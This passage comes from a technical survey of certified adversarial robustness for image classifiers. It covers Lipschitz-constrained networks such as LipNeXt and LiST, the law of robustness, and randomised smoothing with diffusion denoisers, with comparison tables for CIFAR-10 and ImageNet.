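With L = 1, the guaranteed radius is the margin divided by √2, so a margin of 0.5 gives a radius of 0.35. Researchers report these guarantees as certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network labels correctly with a guaranteed radius of at least a stated size. The usual sizes for CIFAR-10 are 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255 (0.14, 0.28 and 0.42), which require margins of 0.20, 0.40 and 0.60. An image with a margin of 0.5 therefore counts at 72/255 but not at 108/255. These sizes are small, since a change of 36/255 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image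 alters each pixel value by about two thirds of a grey level, and a change of 108/255 alters it by about two grey levels.

Computing the guarantee takes only one pass through the network. For networks that label every pixel of a street scene, *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) reports computing certificates about 600 times faster than randomised smoothing. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and gives a probabilistic guarantee.

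### Layers that preserve length

An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects vectors without changing their length, so its spectral norm is 1, and multiplying the norms of any number of such matrices also gives 1. Any matrix with a spectral norm of 1 would give the same guarantee, but it might shrink most changes. If each of ten layers keeps one direction at full length and shrinks another to a quarter, changes in the second direction become about a million times shorter. The network is then much flatter in that direction than the guarantee requires, and its margins are needlessly small.

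The ReLU similarly makes the network less steep than its Lipschitz bound allows. When backpropagation passes a gradient through a ReLU layer, it sets the entries for inactive neurons to zero. If those entries account for half of the gradient's squared length at each layer, the gradient shrinks by a factor of √2 per layer, or 32 over ten layers.

*Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2018) proposed sorting the neurons' values instead. The simplest version puts the larger value first in each pair of neurons. This only reorders the values, so the gradient keeps its length. Taking absolute values also preserves the gradient's length, because it only flips signs. The two operations are the same apart from rotations. Rotating a pair (a, b) by 45 degrees gives (a − b)/√2 and (a + b)/√2, and taking the absolute value of the first number and rotating back gives the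 larger and the smaller of a and b.

In a network of square orthogonal matrices and such activations, every small change keeps exactly its original length, so the product rule gives the true constant. (The layers that reduce an image to a few class scores still have to discard something.)

A residual connection lets a ReLU network avoid this waste. The function x − 2·ReLU(x) equals −|x|, which has a slope of 1 or −1 everywhere except at 0, whereas the product rule gave a bound of 2 for the two-neuron network that computes |x|. In *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025) prove that residual ReLU networks with L = 1 can approximate any function with one output and a Lipschitz constant of 1 on a bounded region.

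### Keeping the matrices orthogonal

An ordinary training step adds a multiple of the gradient to each weight matrix, and the result is generally no longer orthogonal. Parseval networks, which Cisse and colleagues introduced in 2017, therefore penalize the difference between WᵀW and the identity matrix. With a suitable step size, one step on the penalty alone changes each singular value s (the factor by which the matrix stretches one of its principal directions) to s(3 − s²)/2. Repeated steps change a value of 0.5 to 0.69, then 0.87, 0.975 and 0.999. But training also updates the matrix to reduce the classification loss, so it ends up only close to orthogonal.

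Spectral normalisation, which Miyato and colleagues introduced in 2018, divides each weight matrix by its largest singular value. This gives the matrix a Lipschitz constant of one, provided the estimate of that value is accurate. However, a matrix that scaled two directions by 2 and 0.5 then scales them by 1 and 0.25, so it still shrinks the second direction more than the limit requires.

Later methods compute an orthogonal matrix from unconstrained numbers. If θ is any square matrix, A = θ − θᵀ is skew-symmetric, meaning that its transpose is −A. The matrix exponential exp(A) is then orthogonal, and so is the Cayley transform (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹. A 2 × 2 skew-symmetric matrix has one free number, a. Its exponential is a rotation by a radians, and its Cayley transform is a rotation by 2·arctan(a). For a = 1, these angles are 57 and 90 degrees, respectively. Both matrices remain rotations whatever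 value a takes during training.

In 2021 Singla and Feizi applied the exponential to convolutions, and Trockman and Kolter applied the Cayley transform. Both methods require a lot of computation because training has to recompute the orthogonal matrices at every step. The Cayley version also needs Fourier transforms in each convolutional layer. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) say such computational demands have kept most certified networks small, at 32 million weights or fewer.

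### LipNeXt

LipNeXt, which the three researchers published in January 2026, has up to 2 billion weights. A modified training step keeps its matrices orthogonal. Orthogonal matrices form a curved surface, or manifold, within the space of all matrices. The training step discards the part of the gradient that points off this surface, turns the rest into a small skew-symmetric matrix Δ, and multiplies the weight matrix by exp(Δ), a small rotation.

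Exact matrix exponentials are slow to compute, but training steps in large networks are small, so LipNeXt uses I + Δ + ½Δ² instead for the smallest steps. Within the size limit that Hu and colleagues set for this formula, it lengthens a vector by at most two parts in ten million. The errors from a thousand steps could add up to 0.02%, so after each pass through the training data they replace every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one. Without this reset, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255 fell from 73.2% to 72.3%.

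Convolutions are harder to keep orthogonal. For example, a filter that averages neighbouring pixels turns a pattern of alternating 1s and −1s into zeros. Hu and colleagues prove that a filter applied to a single channel, which has one number per position, preserves every length only if it has exactly one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Their theorem assumes that the image wraps around at its edges. Such a filter only shifts the channel and may flip its sign. The theorem does not cover convolutions that mix channels, such as the Cayley and skew-symmetric convolutions, which are orthogonal without being shifts.

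LipNeXt therefore has no filters. Each block mixes the channels with an orthogonal matrix, shifts some of them by one position, and undoes the mixing. In the main CIFAR-10 model, one sixteenth of the channels are shifted in each of four directions. The block then applies another orthogonal matrix and takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels. Over many blocks, the shifts spread information across the image. Ordinary accuracy fell from 85.0% to 62.2% without the shifts, and to 79.0% when every channel was shifted, perhaps because the network then lost information about position.

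The table gives CIFAR-10 results for LipNeXt and some earlier designs. AOL (2022) rescales each matrix so that its norm cannot exceed 1, and BRONet (2025) builds orthogonal convolutions from reflections.

| Network | Weights | Generated training images | Ordinary accuracy | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 72/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley | 21 million | No | 74.6% | 61.4% | 46.4% | 32.1% |
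| Skew-symmetric | 27 million | No | 76.3% | 62.6% | 48.7% | 36.0% |
| AOL | 136 million | No | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| BRONet | 68 million | No | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | No | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | Yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

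At similar size and with the same data, LipNeXt is only slightly better than BRONet. Most of the later improvement comes from adding weights and training on generated images. Certified accuracies are still well below what attacks suggest is possible. The most robust CIFAR-10 network in Bunzel's comparison kept 87.28% accuracy under AutoAttack with ℓ2 perturbations of size 0.5, although nobody has proved that its robust accuracy is that high.

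On ImageNet, a LipNeXt with 2 billion weights reached 57.0% ordinary accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255. Hu and colleagues trained a separate model of the same size for a radius of 1, which reached 41.0% ordinary accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy. The previous best certified accuracy at that radius in their comparison was 14.2%, from a network with 51 million weights. Spread evenly over a 224 × 224 crop, a radius of 1 is still only two thirds of a grey level per pixel value. At 36/255, LipNeXt led by only 0.5 percentage points over a BRONet with 86 million weights, which had already reached 40.7% with the help of generated images. LipNeXt did not use generated images on ImageNet.

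These proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. LipNeXt is trained in bfloat16, which has only two or three significant digits, and Brau and colleagues point out that its guarantee therefore depends on the arithmetic of the whole training process. Such guarantees have failed in practice. Tobler and colleagues found exploitable flaws in the published code of GloRo, an earlier certification method. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of MNIST test digits at a radius of 1.58, although a search found many adversarial examples within that distance.

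### The scale of the loss

A network with L = 1 can separate complicated classes, since dividing any network's scores by its L gives it a constant of 1 without changing its labels. Béthune and colleagues trained a network with L = 1 to fit 99.96% of a set of CIFAR-100 images with random labels. The constraint limits how fast the scores change, not where the boundary can be. If a picture of a cat and a picture of a dog are 0.2 apart, the network can label both correctly, but at least one of them must be within 0.1 of the boundary.

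For a given boundary between two classes, the ideal score is the distance to the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. This function has a Lipschitz constant of one, and its guaranteed radius equals the true distance to the boundary. A single gradient step of that length reaches the boundary, so a network that computes this function is easy to attack at the guaranteed radius.

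The scale of the scores in the loss affects where training puts the decision boundary. Suppose a two-class network has a single score f, which is positive when the network classifies an image correctly, and training multiplies f by a number τ before computing the cross-entropy. (τ is the inverse of the usual "temperature", which divides the scores.) One image has f = 0.5 and another has f = −0.5. The slope of the loss, which determines how strongly an image influences the weights, is e^(τ/2) times as large for the misclassified image, or 1.6 times for τ = 1 and about 22,000 times for τ = 20. With a small τ, training therefore keeps widening the margins of easy images even if hard ones stay wrong, whereas with a large τ it concentrates on the errors and leaves margins small.

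τ matters much less for an unconstrained network, which can scale up its own scores during training. Béthune and colleagues think the default of τ = 1 is partly why networks with L = 1 have a reputation for poor accuracy. With a better value, a small convolutional network with L = 1 reached 88.2% on CIFAR-10. They also prove that as τ approaches zero, the classifier that minimizes the loss can be barely better than guessing, even when the classes do not overlap.

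Training with L = 1 and τ = 32 is equivalent to training with L = 32 and no extra scaling. *LiST*, published in July 2026, uses this equivalence to choose L automatically, based on how well calibrated the network is. When a well-calibrated network gives its labels 80% probability, about 80% of them are correct. After each pass through the training data, LiST finds the temperature T that best calibrates the network on held-out images and replaces L with L/T. For example, an overconfident network with L = 40 and T = 1.25 gets a new L of 32. On CIFAR-10, L settled near 35 from starting values between 0.01 and 10.

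LiST can also subtract an offset from the correct class's score during training, so the network must score that class above the others by a larger margin. The table compares LiST with fixed values of L and with adversarial training, all on versions of ResNet-18. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted probability and accuracy.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Ordinary accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy under AutoAttack, ℓ2 0.5 | Certified, 36/255 |
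|---|---|---|---|---|
| L = 1 | 63.1% | 23.0% | 47.5% | 55.9% |
| L = 4 | 78.2% | 13.5% | 51.8% | 62.1% |
| L = 16 | 85.5% | 3.2% | 46.1% | 47.2% |
| L = 32 | 86.7% | 1.6% | 41.9% | 30.8% |
| L = 128 | 88.6% | 5.5% | 32.8% | 0.8% |
| LiST, no offset | 86.6% | 0.8% | 43.3% | 34.5% |
| LiST, offset of 3 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 53.0% | 63.1% |
| Adversarial training | 87.0% | 7.7% | 61.9% | none |

LiST removes the need to try many values of L but barely changes the balance between accuracy and robustness. With an offset of 3, its accuracy and robustness are close to those of a network with L fixed at 4. Dividing that network's scores by a suitable temperature after training would also improve its calibration, without changing its predicted labels or guaranteed radii. The certified figure for LiST without an offset is uncertain, since the paper gives 25.8% elsewhere for what seems to be the same setting.

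The row for L = 128 shows that a guarantee can be loose even when L is known. Certifying an image at 36/255 with this L requires a margin of 25.6, but the cross-entropy is already close to zero at a margin of 10, so training does little to increase the margin further. The network still resists many attacks at 0.5, more than three times the certified radius, so its slopes near these images must be well below the limit of 128.

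### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, ask how many weights a network needs in order to fit its training data without being steep. For n training examples with d inputs each and a network with p adjustable weights, they prove that L must be at least about

√(nd/p),

up to logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on how closely the network fits the data. Solving n equations usually takes about n unknowns. With only that many weights, L would have to be about √d, and keeping L near 1 takes about nd weights.

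The theorem assumes that the labels are partly random and that the network fits them with a lower average squared error than this randomness alone would produce, which means it has memorised some of the noise. The weights must be bounded, and the output must vary smoothly with them. The inputs, scaled to a length of about 1, must satisfy isoperimetry, which here means that any function with Lipschitz constant L stays within a few multiples of L/√d of its average on almost all inputs. Points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere have this property.

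Suppose the labels are random 1s and −1s. A fixed function with Lipschitz constant L is close to its average nearly everywhere, so the chance that it fits all n labels is at most about e^(−nd/L²). The proof then uses a count of the functions available. A network with p weights can represent roughly e^p noticeably different ones, ignoring logarithms, so the chance that any of them fits is at most about e^(p − nd/L²). This is tiny unless L is at least about √(nd/p).

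The theorem is consistent with the network that fitted random CIFAR-100 labels with L = 1. That network only had to give the correct class the highest score, by however small a margin, while the theorem requires outputs close to the label values. Even a fit that close does not imply good accuracy on new images. Bubeck and Sellke show that roughly nd weights are enough for such a fit by constructing a function with a smooth bump of the right sign around each training point, and this function would be zero for most new inputs.

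For CIFAR-10, n is 50,000 and d is 3,072, so nd is about 154 million. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, which gives a lower limit on L of √(154/11), or 3.7, for images scaled to a length of 1. A CIFAR-10 image with pixel values between 0 and 1 has a length of roughly 28, so the limit in pixel units is about 0.13. At that limit, reducing an output from 1 to 0 would require changing the image by a distance of at least about 7.5. Boundaries in ordinary networks lie within 0.25 of most test images, so the formula would allow a ResNet-18 to be far more robust than it is. The constants weaken the limit further, making it smaller by a factor of at least 512 in the explicit version in Peter (2026), *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*.

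The choice of d also matters. If d were about 20, the nearest-neighbour estimate of the dimension of CIFAR-10 images, instead of 3,072, nd would be only 1 million. Bubeck and Sellke make a similar adjustment for ImageNet and arrive at 10 billion to 100 billion weights, an estimate they call highly speculative.

It is also unclear whether photographs satisfy isoperimetry. Wu, Huang and Zhang drop that assumption in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022), but their limit is only about √(n/p), without the factor d that made the original result striking. Peter keeps the factor d under a weaker assumption that allows more extreme values, as long as a measure of the network's complexity is at most 61n. On CIFAR-10, only networks with fewer than about 800,000 weights meet this condition. For larger networks the guaranteed limit is weaker, and for much larger ones Peter constructs inputs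 for which this weakening is unavoidable.

LipNeXt's scaling results fit the law but are weak evidence for it. On 400 ImageNet classes, quadrupling the network's width raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. The improvement was gradual, and the largest LipNeXt has only a fifth of the lowest number of weights Bubeck and Sellke suggested for ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 without generated images, the number of weights rose from 64 million to 256 million, passing the 154 million mark, but certified accuracy at radius 108/255 fell from 45.9% to 43.3%. Hu and colleagues attribute the fall to overfitting on a small dataset.

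Neither result could contradict the law, which gives a minimum network size for fitting noisy training labels but does not imply that larger networks will do better on test images. Peter cites work on one simple type of model that stays fragile at any size. A direct test would train networks with L = 1, varying the number of weights and training images, and measure how closely their outputs can match noisy training labels.

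## Classifiers that vote over noisy copies of the input

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee for any classifier, even a discontinuous one, whereas a network with L = 1 needs specially built layers. The method adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy, and returns the most common label. Lecuyer and colleagues proposed it as PixelDP and used it to train the first ImageNet classifier with guaranteed radii. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) then proved a larger guarantee and showed that it could not be improved without knowing more about the classifier.

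Let f be the original classifier, called the base classifier, and let ε be Gaussian noise that changes each pixel value independently with standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier is

g(x) = the class that f(x + ε) is most likely to equal.

### How averaging removes a jump

Suppose f labels a single pixel "bright" if its value x is above 0.5 and "dark" otherwise. With σ = 0.25, the share of noisy copies that f labels "bright" is Φ((x − 0.5)/0.25), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Raising the pixel from grey level 127 to 128 flips f's label but raises the "bright" vote share only from 49.7% to 50.3%.

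The same happens for any f, however irregular its regions, and for any number of pixels, because two nearby images have almost the same distribution of noisy copies. If the images are 0.1 apart and σ = 0.5, the two distributions overlap by 92%, so no class's vote share can differ between the images by more than 8 percentage points. The label g(x) still jumps where two classes tie for the most votes, and any classifier that outputs more than one label has such jumps.

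A vote share can change quickly near 50%, but only slowly near 0% or 100%. The inverse function Φ⁻¹ corrects for this by converting the share into a number of standard deviations, so that 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28. In 2019, Levine et al. and Salman et al. proved that the transformed share Φ⁻¹(p(x)) has an ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ for any f. For the single pixel, the transformed share is (x − 0.5)/0.25, a line with a slope of exactly 1/σ, or 4.

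### The guaranteed radius

Let pA be the vote share of the winning class and pB that of the runner-up. If someone changes the image by an ℓ2 distance r, the winner's transformed share falls by at most r/σ and any other class's rises by at most r/σ. The gap between them closes by at most 2r/σ, so the label cannot change within

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

For σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, this gives 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or 0.64. Without the transformation, a bound calculated from the steepest possible slope of the vote share would guarantee only 0.50.

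Cohen and colleagues derived the same formula by finding the worst possible base classifier with the given vote shares. This classifier is linear, with a flat boundary at right angles to the change. In the example, a flat boundary 0.64 from the image puts 90% of the noisy copies on the correct side, and moving the image 0.64 towards the boundary reduces that to 50%. Such a base classifier is always possible, so the vote shares alone cannot guarantee a larger radius. Smoothing a linear classifier changes no labels, and R is the exact distance to its boundary, but the true distance may be greater for a neural network.

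### Counting the votes

Nobody can compute the vote shares of a neural network exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them. They classify 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class, then 100,000 new copies to count its votes. From the count they calculate p, a lower confidence limit on the class's vote share pA, and they assume that all the remaining votes go to one other class. The radius is then σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

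The limit is set so that the procedure has at most a 0.1% chance of returning too large a radius for an image. This error can occur because the noise is drawn at random and the draw may be unrepresentative. If the draw is representative, the guarantee covers every change within the radius, including changes designed with full knowledge of the network.

If 90,000 of 100,000 copies vote for the winner and σ = 0.5, the guaranteed radius is 0.63, slightly less than the 0.64 it would be if the true share were known to be exactly 90%. With 90 votes out of 100, it is only about 0.38. The radius is limited even when the vote is unanimous, because a finite sample cannot rule out rare errors. The largest possible guaranteed radius is about 3.8σ with 100,000 copies and about 3.2σ with 10,000.

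Hu and colleagues argue that even a 0.1% rate of false guarantees makes the method unsuitable where security is critical, and that lowering the rate requires many more noisy copies. The second claim seems overstated. In the example with 90,000 votes, reducing the permitted failure rate to one in a million lowers the radius only from 0.632 to 0.628, with the same number of copies. Cohen and colleagues also found that certified accuracy depended little on the failure rate. But no number of copies can reduce the rate to zero, whereas a deterministic certificate can be false only because of rounding errors or faulty code.

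Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds. At that speed, 50,000 photographs take more than 1,500 hours on one graphics processor (*RRISE*, 2026). Predicting a label without a radius is much faster. With 100 copies, it took 0.15 seconds and gave 65% accuracy, although the procedure declined to answer for 12% of images because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, it declined for 1%. An attacker can often make the procedure decline by moving an image almost as far as the guaranteed radius, where the vote may be nearly tied even though the label of g has not changed.

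### From 49% to 71% on ImageNet

The guarantee holds for any base classifier, but it is useful only if the classifier usually recognises noisy images. With σ = 0.5, the noise in a typical pixel value is about half the range from black to white, and ordinary training doesn't include noise that large. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained a ResNet-50 on noisy photographs. It reached 49% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 and 37% at a radius of 1. At the time, smoothing was the only method that could certify predictions on full-size ImageNet photographs.

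Salman and colleagues (2020) avoided retraining the classifier by placing a denoiser in front of it. The denoiser and classifier together count as one base classifier, so the guarantee still applies. Their certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was only 33%. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, raised it to 71.1% by using a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise of many strengths, as the denoiser. They rescaled each noisy copy to match the diffusion model's training images, set the model to the copy's noise level, denoised the copy and passed it to an ordinary classifier. Neither model needed further training.

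Diffusion models usually generate an image in many steps, adding a little fresh noise at each one. Carlini and colleagues apply the model only once, which gives a blurry but mostly faithful image, whereas the full process tends to add sharp details that can belong to another class. A many-step version without fresh noise did better than a single step on CIFAR-10, but it ran the diffusion model 35 times per copy. Training on many noise levels also helped. On CIFAR-10 images with σ = 0.5, an ordinary classifier was 60.1% accurate when a denoiser trained only on that noise level cleaned the images first, and 72.3% accurate when a standard diffusion model did.

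Part of the gain on ImageNet comes from the classifier. Carlini and colleagues used one with 305 million weights that is 88.6% accurate on ordinary photographs. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (Lei, Berner and colleagues, 2025) repeated the method with a classifier that is 81.35% accurate. Certified accuracy at radius 1 fell from 54.3% to 41.4%, no better than that of the best networks trained specially on noisy images.

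In their own method, Lei and colleagues first train a vision transformer to represent a photograph in nearly the same way at neighbouring noise levels, then train it on the labels. The method uses no separate denoiser, so each noisy copy needs only one pass through one network. Their largest model took 1 minute 41 seconds to certify a photograph with 100,000 copies, while the diffusion method took 3 minutes 52 seconds with only 10,000.

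Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, kept the diffusion model and retrained the classifier. The diffusion model's estimate of the noise is slightly wrong, so its output differs from a clean photograph. They use a gradient step to find noise for which this difference misleads the classifier more, then train the classifier on the denoised image. This is adversarial training, except that the search changes the noise.

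| Certified accuracy on ImageNet | Test images | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 2 | Radius 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 500 | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | 1,000 | 71.1% | 54.3% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| Lei and colleagues, 2025 | 500 | 64.0% | 51.2% | 32.6% | not given |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | 100 | 74% | 64% | 40% | 29% |

Each figure uses the best σ for its radius. The last row has the highest numbers, but with 100 test images the 64% could easily be off by nine points either way. On the same 100 images, the 2022 method reached 54%, or 59% after ordinary retraining on denoised images, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

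Some work from 2026 aims mainly to reduce computation. *RRISE* is designed to replace most of the voting with a second model that estimates the radius. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) treats the network as linear near each image and uses this approximation to calculate the effect of the noise, which makes certification nearly ten times as fast.

At radius 1 on ImageNet, smoothing certifies more than twice as many images as LipNeXt, the best deterministic network in the previous section, which certifies 22.4% of them. Smoothing also leads on CIFAR-10. Carlini and colleagues certified 63.8% of test images at radius 0.5 with a denoiser and a classifier trained only on CIFAR-10, while the largest LipNeXt certified 55.8% at the smaller radius of 0.42, with the help of generated images. However, LipNeXt needs only one pass per image.

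### What the vote leaves unchanged

Smoothing leaves the base network as steep as before, so a tiny change to a single noisy copy can still flip that copy's label. The guarantee doesn't hold without the vote. The vote works because random noise rarely lands on the errors that a search finds, as the 2013 experiments showed, so rare errors close to an image affect few votes. It can't correct errors that fill a large part of the region around the image. If a flat boundary lies 0.1 from an image and σ = 0.5, 42% of the noisy copies fall on the wrong side.

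More noise allows larger radii but erases detail that the classifier needs. Carlini and colleagues' ImageNet results show both effects:

| σ | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2 | Radius 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 35.5% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

The zeros come from the number of copies. They used 10,000, which cannot guarantee more than 3.2σ, or 0.8 for σ = 0.25.

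The best σ varies from image to image, but choosing it for each image can invalidate the proof, because a change to the image might change the choice. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) proves that the guarantee still holds if σ is constant throughout the guaranteed region. The method uses a second smoothed classifier to choose σ and certify that choice, and the final radius is the smaller of the two classifiers' radii. This takes about 60% more time. On ImageNet, it certified 60.6% of images at radius 0.5, 48.0% at radius 1 and 17.0% at radius 2. In the same comparison, the best fixed σ for each radius certified more images (64.4%, 52.4% and 24.0%), but no single fixed σ achieved all three results.

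Gaussian smoothing is also poorly suited to ℓ∞ perturbations. Changing each of d pixel values by ε gives an ℓ2 length of ε√d, so a radius R covers such changes only up to

ε = R/√d.

On CIFAR-10, covering every change of up to eight grey levels per pixel value, the usual limit, requires a certified ℓ2 radius of R = 1.74. The highest certified accuracy at radius 1.75 in Sun and colleagues' comparison was 8.8%, whereas the best adversarially trained network keeps 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack at the eight-level ℓ∞ limit. For a 224 × 224 photograph, even four grey levels require R = 6.1. With 100,000 noisy copies, certifying that radius would require noise with a standard deviation σ of at least 1.6, more than the full range from black to white, even if every copy got the same label.

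Classifiers can tolerate more noise on larger images, which offsets some of this. Averaging each 4 × 4 block of a 224 × 224 image gives a 56 × 56 image and reduces the noise to a quarter. A classifier that needs no finer detail could tolerate four times as much noise on the larger image. R would also be four times as large, and the guaranteed change per pixel would stay the same. In practice, Carlini and colleagues and Lei and colleagues used the same noise levels, from 0.25 to 1, for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.
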